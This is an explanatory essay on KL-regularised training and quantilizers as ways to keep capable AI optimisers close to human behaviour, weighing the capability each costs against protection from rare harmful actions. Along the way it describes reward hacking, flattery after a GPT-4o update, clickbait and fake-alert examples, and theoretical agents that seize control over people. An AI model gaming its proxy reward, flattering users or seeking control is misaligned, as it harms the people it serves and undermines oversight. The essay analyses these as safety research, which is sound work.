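# Keeping an AI system close to human behaviour: what KL regularisation costs in capability

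## What does it mean to keep an optimiser close to human behaviour?

KL regularisation is a method for training a system to earn a reward while keeping its behaviour statistically close to a reference, usually a model of what people do. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models use it mostly to stop a model from drifting into text that earns a high reward but reads badly. Some AI safety researchers want to use it on systems much more capable than people, which might find unintended ways to earn their reward. Keeping such a system close to human behaviour could rule out the worst of these, but it may also rule out whatever would make the system better than the people it learned from.

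### An example: choosing headlines

Suppose human editors at a news site have spent years choosing a headline for each morning's lead story. They picked a plain headline nine times out of ten and a lurid one otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the editors' policy is "90% plain, 10% lurid". The editors are the *demonstrators*, the people whose recorded behaviour a system learns from. The site now trains a model on its archive to predict which headline the editors would pick. This model, the *imitator*, only approximates the editors, because even a long archive leaves some situations out.

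The owners want more than imitation, so they train a second system to raise clicks, which they can measure. Clicks are its *proxy reward*. The owners' *true utility* is what they actually want, something like a readership that trusts the site and keeps coming back, and clicks don't fully measure it. The owners therefore limit how far the second system's behaviour can move from the imitator's. The imitator is then called the *reference policy* (other names in the literature are base policy, anchor and prior).

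Commercial recommender systems already work roughly this way. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) takes the previously deployed recommender as the reference and treats clicks or purchases as the reward. It keeps the new system close to the old one because the logs show how users reacted only to items that the old system recommended, which leaves little data for estimating how a very different system would perform.

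If the site in the example simply maximised clicks, it would run a lurid headline every morning and then look for something worse. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) lists real cases of the same problem, including a simulated humanoid that learned a crazy way of walking and link-selection systems that raised click-through on social media and affected users in ways the designers never sought. For much more capable systems, the paper relies on theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that when resources are limited, optimising only some of the features people care about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by a standard that counts all of them. Earlier work by Cohen and two co-authors argued that an agent which makes near-maximal long-term reward almost certain must have extensive control over anything that threatens it, including people.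 These results concern idealised agents under stated assumptions, and nobody has observed the extreme case.

A familiar, mild case is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded admiringly to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce this sort of flattery when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate.

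### Measuring the distance

Write π for the new policy and ρ for the reference policy. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. For each action one takes the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, then its logarithm, and averages the results over the actions that the *new* policy takes. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.72. Cohen and colleagues offer a helpful reading: imagine an onlooker who does not know which of the two policies is acting. If it is in fact the new one, the divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the onlooker can expect to collect.

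With two possible outcomes the formula is short. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning where an answer is either right or wrong, writes it as

η ln(η/α) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − α)),

with α for the reference probability of the outcome and η for the new one. For the headlines, α is 0.1. A policy that goes lurid half the time has η = 0.5, and the two terms come to 0.80 and −0.29, which makes 0.51 nats. A policy that is always lurid has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. In general, taking one particular action with certainty costs the logarithm of one over its reference probability. That is 6.9 nats for something the reference does one time in a thousand and 13.8 nats for something it does one time in a million. Sorting varied outputs into two bins can hide differences between the policies but cannot invent them, so a two-outcome figure is a lower bound on the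 full divergence.

The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the half-lurid case gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. The difference is more important when the reference policy gives something a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it does so for a third kind of headline, an outright fabrication. If the new policy prints one with any probability at all, the ratio of the two probabilities has a zero denominator, and the divergence is infinite and exceeds any finite allowance. The new policy can, however, drop one of the editors' habits altogether and add only modestly to the divergence. This measure therefore penalises the new policy heavily for doing what the reference rarely does, and fairly lightly for leaving things out.

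People concerned with safety like KL divergence because of that asymmetry. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. They prove that under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A cap of 5% would let the news site print its most clickable fabrication on one morning in twenty, which a KL constraint would forbid.

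But this depends on the probability being exactly zero. Language models give at least a little probability to every possible next word, so an imitator will nearly always give some chance to things its demonstrators would never do. The KL penalty for doing those things is then finite, and Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how small it can be.

### The objective and its solution

The training objective subtracts a charge for divergence from the expected reward:

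maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ).

Here r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the penalty, in units of reward per nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a departure of a given size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly states that β "prices movement away from the reference".

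The problem has an exact solution. Take each action's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs almost nothing. Substituting π* into the objective and rearranging turns it into

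β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as evidence.

The formula is easiest to read in terms of odds. If one action earns β more reward than another, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in its favour by 2.72. If it earns 2β more, the best policy multiplies them by 2.72 squared. If a lurid headline earns a reward of 1 and a plain one earns 0, the best policy changes with β as follows.

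| Penalty strength β | Lurid headlines | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

With a very large β, the system behaves almost exactly like the imitator, and the reward hardly matters. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy shifts all its probability to the highest-reward action in the *support* of the reference policy, which is the set of actions to which the reference policy gives a probability above zero. The fabricated headline has a reference probability of exactly zero, so the system cannot choose it at any positive β, however many clicks it would bring. If the penalty is removed altogether, the system can choose that headline.

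The KL penalty has a purpose even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without it, the best policy for a language model is to produce its top-scoring text every time, or to choose among the top few if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and argue that nobody wants a language model that always produces the same text.

Actual training only approximates π*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) by training a model to write continuations with a positive tone, a task whose reward function they knew. They estimated the ideal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the trained model earned clearly less than the ideal policy at the same divergence, but more training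 closed most of the gap.

### A price or a cap, per step or in total

Instead of penalising divergence, one can cap it by maximising the expected reward subject to a divergence of at most, say, 2 nats. This cap is called a KL budget. In theory, the two forms are nearly equivalent. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the best policy's divergence never falls as the penalty weakens, so for a fixed reward one can use the table above to find the β that matches a given budget. For instance, a budget of 0.41 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5.

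The equivalence breaks when the system discovers something new. Suppose it learns that a fake emergency alert earns a reward of 20, and the imitator gives such an alert one chance in a million. With β fixed at 1, the site would run fake alerts on 99.8% of mornings under the formula, at a divergence of almost 14 nats, because the reward outweighs the penalty. A budget of 2 nats would limit the alerts to about 18% of mornings. That is still a great many fake alerts, but the limit would stay the same if the reward rose to 200.

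Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a constant penalty. The agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty became negligible or, with a stronger penalty, made no progress, so they switched to a budget. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when it fell short. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

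A figure in nats also means little unless we know how much behaviour it covers. The news site picks a headline every day, while a language model picks hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one answer. The divergence over a whole episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, because the probability of a sequence is a product of step-by-step probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The expectation is over the situations the new policy reaches, since later steps depend on what happened earlier. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language-model training usually applies the penalty to each token as the model produces it, but gives the reward once, at the end of the answer.

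Going lurid half the time adds 0.51 nats of KL divergence each morning, or 186 nats over a year. A limit of 20 nats for the year would allow the system to go lurid with certainty on eight mornings, if it kept to the editors' usual habits on all the others. It would also allow a single act to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in 485 million. A cap on each step therefore prevents sudden extreme acts but lets small departures add up. A cap on the total limits how far they add up, but lets the system use the whole allowance at once. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to count the total.

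### How the method reached language models

The exponential solution predates its use in language models. Dymetman traces it to control theory, where Kappen and Todorov reached it separately in 2005 and 2007, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. In *Sequence Tutor*, an early link between the two fields, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took networks trained on existing melodies and molecules and tuned them with hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory. They kept the tuned network close to the original because they thought nobody could fully trust such rewards.

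In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model. The reward came from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of several texts a person would prefer. Such a network is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the penalty kept the policy close to text that the network could score reliably. It also kept the writing coherent and on topic, which the reward for style did not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the same penalty to every token to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy reward so far that true utility falls. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still penalise divergence from a reference policy in 2026, although some developers of reasoning models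 have dropped the penalty.

The penalty does not improve the reward in any of this work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage a bad proxy can do without changing the proxy. In summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text even with the penalty in place. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were rewarding copying because copied text is quick to check.

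### The argument that closeness costs capability

Everything so far concerns what the constraint prevents. The worry about capability starts from the same formula, and one can set it out in steps:

1. Results better than any person's come, at least in part, from actions or sequences of actions that people rarely or never take.
2. A KL constraint towards a human reference policy makes an action more expensive the rarer it is among people, and makes it impossible if its reference probability is zero.
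3. A tight constraint therefore leaves little room for the actions that superhuman results require.
4. So under a tight constraint, performance stays near the demonstrators' level.

The bluntest version of the argument uses a task like curing cancer. No one has done this, so any course of action that succeeds is improbable under every distribution of human behaviour. A system therefore cannot be required both to find a cure and to do only what humans would be likely to do. The same objection applies to quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best fraction of what the reference policy would do.

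Supporters of the constraint accept much of this argument. Cohen and colleagues write that the approach "limits the upside of RL" (reinforcement learning) because it gives up optimal policies. They say their own proposal, which ties the agent to a more cautious kind of imitator, could reach "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance. They therefore concede less than the argument concludes, since they still expect such a system to beat people, though not by as much as an unconstrained one might. They have not tested either expectation experimentally, because nobody yet knows a practical way to build the cautious imitator.

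One objection to the argument is that superhuman results may not need strange actions, because a system could string together steps that are each ordinary. Suppose it makes a hundred choices in a row, each time taking an option that people take one time in a hundred. No single choice would be surprising, but if the choices are independent, the reference policy gives the whole sequence a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰, and the divergence is about 460 nats. A limit of 5 nats per step would allow this sequence, but a budget of 20 nats for the whole episode would not. The objection therefore holds only under the per-step limit, which also allows the system to end up in a situation no human has been in. We can then no longer rely on closeness to human behaviour to tell whether that situation is good.

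A better reply, and the one I think seriously weakens step 4, is that people are inconsistent. They sometimes do excellent work and often do not, so a system that reliably did what they do on a good day would outperform nearly all of them on average without doing anything new. In the headline example, raising a one-in-ten choice to 86% of mornings took only 1.58 nats. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result with a KL penalty: after a correction for length, labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones in the training data about 65% of the time. However, those human summaries were written by Reddit users about their own posts, which makes them easy to improve on, and writing a good short summary every time is very different from doing something that no person has ever done.

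## How much can performance rise for a given divergence from human behaviour?

KL divergence puts a number on the gap between doing reliably what people sometimes do and doing what they almost never do. Suppose the reference policy takes some valuable action with probability δ, and the new policy takes it with probability p. The lowest possible divergence comes from the two-outcome formula in the previous section, with the valuable action as one outcome and everything else as the other:

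p · ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ)).

This is the minimum divergence, in nats, that the action requires, and the new policy achieves it by keeping all the other actions in their original proportions. At p = 1 the minimum is ln(1/δ), as before. For a rare action and a p below 1, it is approximately p · ln(1/δ) minus a term of at most 0.69 nats.

The valuable "action" may be a set of actions that would all succeed. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses this case for language models whose answers a checker marks right or wrong, and gives a toy example with five possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three, which total 50%, are right. A policy that gives only those three answers, in their original proportions, is always right and diverges from the reference by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.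 A policy that always gives the first answer is also always right, but it diverges by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Dymetman proves that, of all the policies that are always right, the one that keeps the original proportions is closest to the reference.

δ should be the combined probability, under the reference policy, of every output that would succeed. If a million different research plans would each cure a disease, and the reference policy gives each plan a probability of one in a trillion, then curing the disease every time requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. Always producing one particular plan would require 27.6 nats.

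### An action that people take one time in a million

Let δ be one in a million. Taking the action every time requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, but a limit of 5 nats lets the policy take it 41% of the time. A limit of 1 nat allows 9.5%, 2 nats allow 18% and 10 nats allow 76%, so each extra nat adds between six and ten percentage points.

The policy can take such a rare action this often because KL divergence is an average. On the 41% of occasions when the policy takes the action, the log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities is 12.9, since the action has become about 411,000 times as likely. On the other 59%, the log-ratio is −0.53, so the weighted average is 5. A moderate divergence can therefore include an enormous change in the probability of one action, provided the policy changes little else.

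Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, under a fixed KL budget, the highest achievable p shrinks like 1/ln(1/δ) as the action gets rarer. The proof starts from the formula for KL divergence. As δ falls towards zero, p must fall too, because otherwise p · ln(p/δ) would exceed any fixed budget. Once p is small, every other term is negligible beside p · ln(1/δ), so the highest p is roughly the budget divided by ln(1/δ). The decline is slow because making an action a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to make it certain.

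Russo compares this with a constraint on chi-squared divergence. To compute it, one takes the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each action, subtracts one, squares the result, and averages over the reference policy's actions. Squaring gives large ratios far more weight than taking their logarithms, as KL does. A policy that always takes the one-in-a-million action has a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. Under a fixed chi-squared budget, the highest achievable probability p of an action shrinks like the square root of its reference probability δ, much faster than under a fixed KL budget.

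| Reference probability δ | Price of certainty (nats) | Highest p with a KL budget of 5 | Highest p with a chi-squared budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 80% | 7.2% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 41% | 0.22% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 27% | 0.007% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 20% | 0.0002% |

A chi-squared budget of 5 and a KL budget of 5 nats are not equivalent, so the useful comparison is how fast each column falls. A KL budget still leaves a fair amount of room for actions that people almost never take. This helps capability if the rare action is brilliant, but the same formula applies if it is disastrous.

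A common training method called *success conditioning* imposes the chi-squared constraint implicitly. Developers collect many attempts at a task, discard the failures and train the system to imitate the rest. Russo proves that, if this is done exactly, it is the best update (to a first approximation) within a certain chi-squared distance of the original behaviour. That distance depends on how much the chance of success varies with the choice of action in the data, so the policy hardly moves when the choice makes little difference.

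In one of Russo's examples, a reference policy picks evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only its successes means choosing the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A policy that always chose the better option would diverge from the reference policy by just 0.69 nats, but it would still succeed only 50.5% of the time.

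This example weakens the reply that a system could beat people by always doing what they do on a good day. That would work if good days came from good choices, but if they come mostly from luck, a system that copies the choices gets little of the success, however much divergence its designers allow.

### Why a penalty acts like a switch

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the probability of a rare action rises unevenly as β falls. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(1/β). For the one-in-a-million action, this gives the following probabilities.

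| Penalty strength β | Success rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.06 | 95% | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The system almost never succeeds when the penalty β is 0.1 and almost always succeeds when it is 0.05. The success rate passes 50% at β = 0.072 (1/13.8). Cutting β by just over a quarter, from 0.086 to 0.062, raises the success rate from 10% to 90%.

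The threshold is β · ln(1/δ), the penalty for taking the action every time. The system rarely takes the action when the reward it adds is below this threshold, and takes it almost every time when the reward is above it. The fake emergency alert added a reward of 20, which exceeded the threshold.

Penalties and budgets produce the same set of policies, as the previous section explained, but misjudging a penalty can change the success rate far more than misjudging a budget. Setting a budget of 6 nats instead of 5 raises the success rate by about seven percentage points, while setting β at 0.06 instead of 0.08 raises it by more than seventy.

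The threshold is also hard to know in advance. Dymetman points out that the β needed for a given success rate depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. To reach 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. By the same formula, β must be about 0.062 if it succeeds one time in a million. Dymetman therefore suggests estimating the reference policy's success rate from samples, choosing a target rate, and calculating β from the two. The estimate is easy to get when the reference succeeds one time in ten, but at one in a million, developers would need to draw and check millions of samples to see more than a few successes.

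### The square-root bound

Many rewards come in degrees, as with the quality of an essay or the profit from a trade. For these there is a general ceiling on how much the average reward can rise, and it grows only with the square root of the divergence. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), researchers first noticed the square-root pattern in experiments with language models, and a proof followed later. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the bound as

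gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL),

where the gain is the new policy's average reward minus the reference policy's.

The bound assumes that the divergence is finite and that the reward under the reference policy is *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. σ measures the reward's spread. It equals the reward's standard deviation if the distribution is normal and is at least that large otherwise.

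The proof is short given the solution in the previous section. No policy can push the objective E[r] − β · KL above β · ln Z, so for every policy and every positive β,

E[r] ≤ β · KL + β · ln Z.

Now measure the reward from its average under the reference policy, so that E[r] is the gain. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the last term to σ²/(2β), which leaves

gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β).

Here β is used only in the proof, and the bound holds for any positive value of it. The bound is lowest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where the two terms are equal and add up to σ · √(2 · KL).

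Half a nat of divergence therefore allows an improvement of at most one σ, 2 nats allow two and 8 nats allow four. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If the quality of people's work on a task follows a normal distribution, the best policy reaches this bound. With 2 nats, a system could work on average at a level that people reach once in 44 attempts, and with 8 nats, at a level they reach about once in 32,000.

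Mroueh stresses that no better training algorithm can break the ceiling, because it depends only on the reference policy and the reward. The ceiling is higher when rewards under the reference policy have a fatter tail. For one broad class of such distributions, Mroueh's bound has an additional term proportional to the divergence. Very high rewards are much more common under an exponential distribution than under a normal distribution with the same spread, so a divergence of 8 nats allows a gain of up to 10.4 standard deviations instead of four. A system kept close to human behaviour should therefore gain most in fields where the best human work is many times better than typical work, assuming that the reward measures quality correctly. If the reward is only a proxy, the bound applies to the proxy and may not hold for true utility.

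When the reward has a fixed range, the bound needs no assumption about tails. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives it as R√(KL/2) for rewards between zero and a maximum R. This version can be very loose because it depends only on the KL and the range of the reward, not on how rarely the reference policy succeeds. For the one-in-a-million action with a reward of 0 or 1, a KL of half a nat caps the gain at 50 percentage points, while the formula for the KL needed to raise that action's probability allows only about five.

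*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy's gain exactly equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences, one taken in each direction. In the headline example, at β = 0.5, lurid headlines rise from 10% to 45%, a gain of 0.35. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.41 nats and the divergence in the other direction is 0.29, so half their sum is also 0.35. The paper also shows how to use samples from the reference policy to compute the whole curve of gain against divergence before any training.

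### Picking the best of n attempts

*Best-of-n* sampling improves on a reference policy without any training. The system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Every answer it returns is one that the reference policy produced, but good answers appear more often than before, so the resulting policy diverges from the reference. Its divergence is at most

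ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by replacing each answer with its rank among everything the reference policy might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draws gives the formula. Mroueh's proof takes essentially this approach.

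If rewards follow a normal distribution and no two answers tie, the formula is exact, and one can compare best-of-n with the square-root ceiling.

| Samples n | Divergence (nats) | Average gain, in standard deviations | Ceiling at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n reaches 92% to 95% of the ceiling here. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation by proving that, for long outputs, best-of-n comes close to the best KL-constrained policy if n is the exponential of the KL budget. The proof assumes that the parts of an output are independent and that their rewards add up. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies models in which later parts depend on earlier ones.

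Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on real models with two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n lay on or near the theoretical limit throughout. Three common training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short of it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The researchers did not establish why. A trained system may therefore gain much less at a given KL divergence than the formulas allow. But best-of-n takes a lot of compute to run, and getting close to the limit at the highest divergences took almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

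The researchers estimated the theoretical limit in these experiments from 10,000 samples per prompt. If the model could produce a far better answer once in a million samples, the estimate would almost certainly miss it, because 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including it.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n. Researchers including Stiennon and colleagues had treated it as the exact value for years. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the reference policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the good one almost every time, but the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

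The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. It overstates the divergence when n is large enough that the draws almost certainly include the best output, because further draws then change almost nothing. In the example of the one-in-a-million action, best-of-n with ten million draws takes the action 99.995% of the time. The true divergence is then 13.8 nats, while the formula gives 15.1. With a billion draws, the true divergence is still 13.8 nats, but the formula gives 19.7.

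Treating a KL budget as picking the best of a certain number of human attempts is a fair guide when quality is normally distributed, but it greatly underestimates how often a policy can take rare actions. By the formula, 5 nats corresponds to about 400 attempts. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so picking the best of 400 attempts produces the one-in-a-million action about 0.04% of the time. A policy with a KL budget of 5 nats can take that action 41% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 530,000 attempts to match that rate.

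### What is impossible and what is only expensive

The only absolute limit set by a finite divergence budget is that the new policy must stay within the support of the reference, the range of actions the reference might take. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded behaviour, proves this and also shows that staying within the support does not limit the divergence. For example, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance μ apart have the same support, but their divergence is μ²/2, which has no upper limit. Staying within the range of things people might do is therefore a much weaker requirement than staying close to what they usually do.

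If the demonstrators always did the same thing, the support would contain a single action, and a perfect copy of them could not be improved within any finite KL budget. Real people vary, and language models give every action some probability, so for them the absolute limit rarely applies, and the divergence needed for a given improvement matters more.

The KL divergence needed to make a system take an action reliably depends on how rare the action is under the reference policy, not on how good the result is. Suppose a task requires 200 separate decisions, and people get each one right 90% of the time. A flawless run happens once in 1.4 billion attempts, so perhaps nobody has ever managed one, and a system that did it every time would look superhuman. Its divergence from human behaviour would be 21 nats in total, or about 0.1 nats per decision. Now suppose the task is to type ten letters,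 and the reference policy chooses each one evenly from the alphabet. Always typing one particular string is unimpressive, but it requires a larger divergence of 32.6 nats.

Variation between people can greatly reduce the divergence needed for high performance. Suppose one demonstrator in a thousand is a master of the task, and the reference policy models the whole crowd, including how a person's earlier moves reveal their skill. The reference then produces every possible sequence of moves at least a thousandth as often as the master would. A policy that behaves like the master throughout the task therefore diverges from the reference by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however long the task lasts. This limit does not apply to a policy that surpasses the master. Each further improvement adds more divergence if it relies on moves that even the master rarely makes.

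The argument that closeness to human behaviour limits capability therefore depends on the combined probability of all the plans that would work, which is often unknown. For a task like curing cancer, the argument is strong if that probability is one in 10²⁰⁰, but weak if it is one in a billion, because 21 nats would then be enough. Developers can calculate the probability that a language model gives to any plan they write down, but they cannot add up the probabilities of all the plans that would work when nobody knows what those plans are.

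## What does a guarantee against rare disasters cost in performance?

A KL budget limits only an average across actions, so a system with a budget of 5 nats can take a one-in-a-million action 41% of the time. A stricter rule would cap the probability of each action separately, for instance at 100 times its probability under the reference policy. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the best policy under such a rule and called it a quantilizer.

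### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the reference policy reaches a fraction q. It then samples one of them in proportion to their probabilities under that policy. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the action with the highest proxy reward in the reference policy's support.

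An action above the cut-off gets a probability of ρ(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its reference probability that fits within the top q counts. This last rule matters in the headline example. The editors chose lurid headlines 10% of the time, so with q = 0.2 the top fifth consists of all the lurid headlines and an equal share of plain ones, and the quantilizer picks a lurid headline on half of mornings. With q = 0.1 it picks one every morning.

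MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. One way to do this is to make people die of some other illness first. A maximiser might choose that plan if its proxy reward counts only cancer. People would almost never choose it, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most 100 times as often as they do.

Best-of-100 sampling and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both cap the increase in any output's probability at a factor of 100, but best-of-100 gains less because only the very best outputs come near that cap. If quality follows a normal distribution, best-of-100 gains 2.51 standard deviations on average, while the quantilizer gains 2.67.

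### Why hidden costs rise at most 1/q-fold

The definition already contains the cap: a quantilizer gives no action a probability above ρ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be an action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (ρ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ ρ(a) · c(a),

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a. The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the reference policy. If the people whom the system imitates cause $1,000 of unnoticed harm a day on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most $100,000 a day on average. Its designers do not have to know what the harm consists of, since the inequality holds for every possible c.

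No policy with this guarantee earns a higher proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, the guarantee fails when that action carries all the hidden cost, because the expected cost rises by the same factor as the action's probability. So a policy that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost must cap each action's probability at 1/q times its reference probability. Under that cap, a policy earns the most proxy reward by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. They reach one when the chosen actions have a combined reference probability of q, so this policy is the quantilizer.

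Taylor's later restatement, *Another view of quantilizers*, treats the proxy reward as an estimate of true utility. The estimate may be badly wrong about any single action, but it must not exceed the true utility by much on average over the reference policy's actions. An adversary then chooses the true utility that makes the agent do as badly as possible. The agent's best response is to quantilize with some value of q, or to do nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a result better than zero.

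### What the cap does to performance

If no action can become more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely, the probability of a one-in-a-million success can rise to only 0.015%, compared with 41% under a KL budget of 5 nats. The quantilizer also uses all 5 nats, because every action it takes has become about 148 times as likely.

The loss is much smaller when success comes in degrees. The table compares the two constraints at equal divergence for a task where quality follows a normal distribution and for an all-or-nothing task where the reference policy succeeds one time in a million.

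| q | Divergence (nats) | Quality gain, quantilizer (standard deviations) | Quality gain, best policy under a KL budget | Rare success, quantilizer | Rare success, best policy under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 0.001% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 0.01% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 1% | 71% |

For essays or trading profits, the guarantee lowers performance by roughly a third of a standard deviation. For an achievement much rarer than q, it removes nearly all of the performance. In exchange, the quantilizer caps how much more often than people it can cause a disaster, which no KL budget does. Under a budget of 5 nats, a disaster that people cause one time in a trillion could happen 20% of the time, which is 200 billion times as often, and this factor grows without limit as the disaster gets rarer.

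A KL *penalty* does imply a cap if the proxy reward has a fixed range. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy makes no action more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, the cap is again 148. But the cap grows exponentially with R. The fake emergency alert, which earned 20 at β = 1, could become up to 485 million times as likely.

### When success is as rare as disaster

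The cap applies equally to brilliant and disastrous actions. If people achieve something one time in a million, a quantilizer can achieve it reliably only if q is about one in a million. At that value of q, it can also make a disaster up to a million times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers out of language models, gives the example of a model that writes out what a good person would do. A single sample is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world or, for the same reason, to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Taking more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely.

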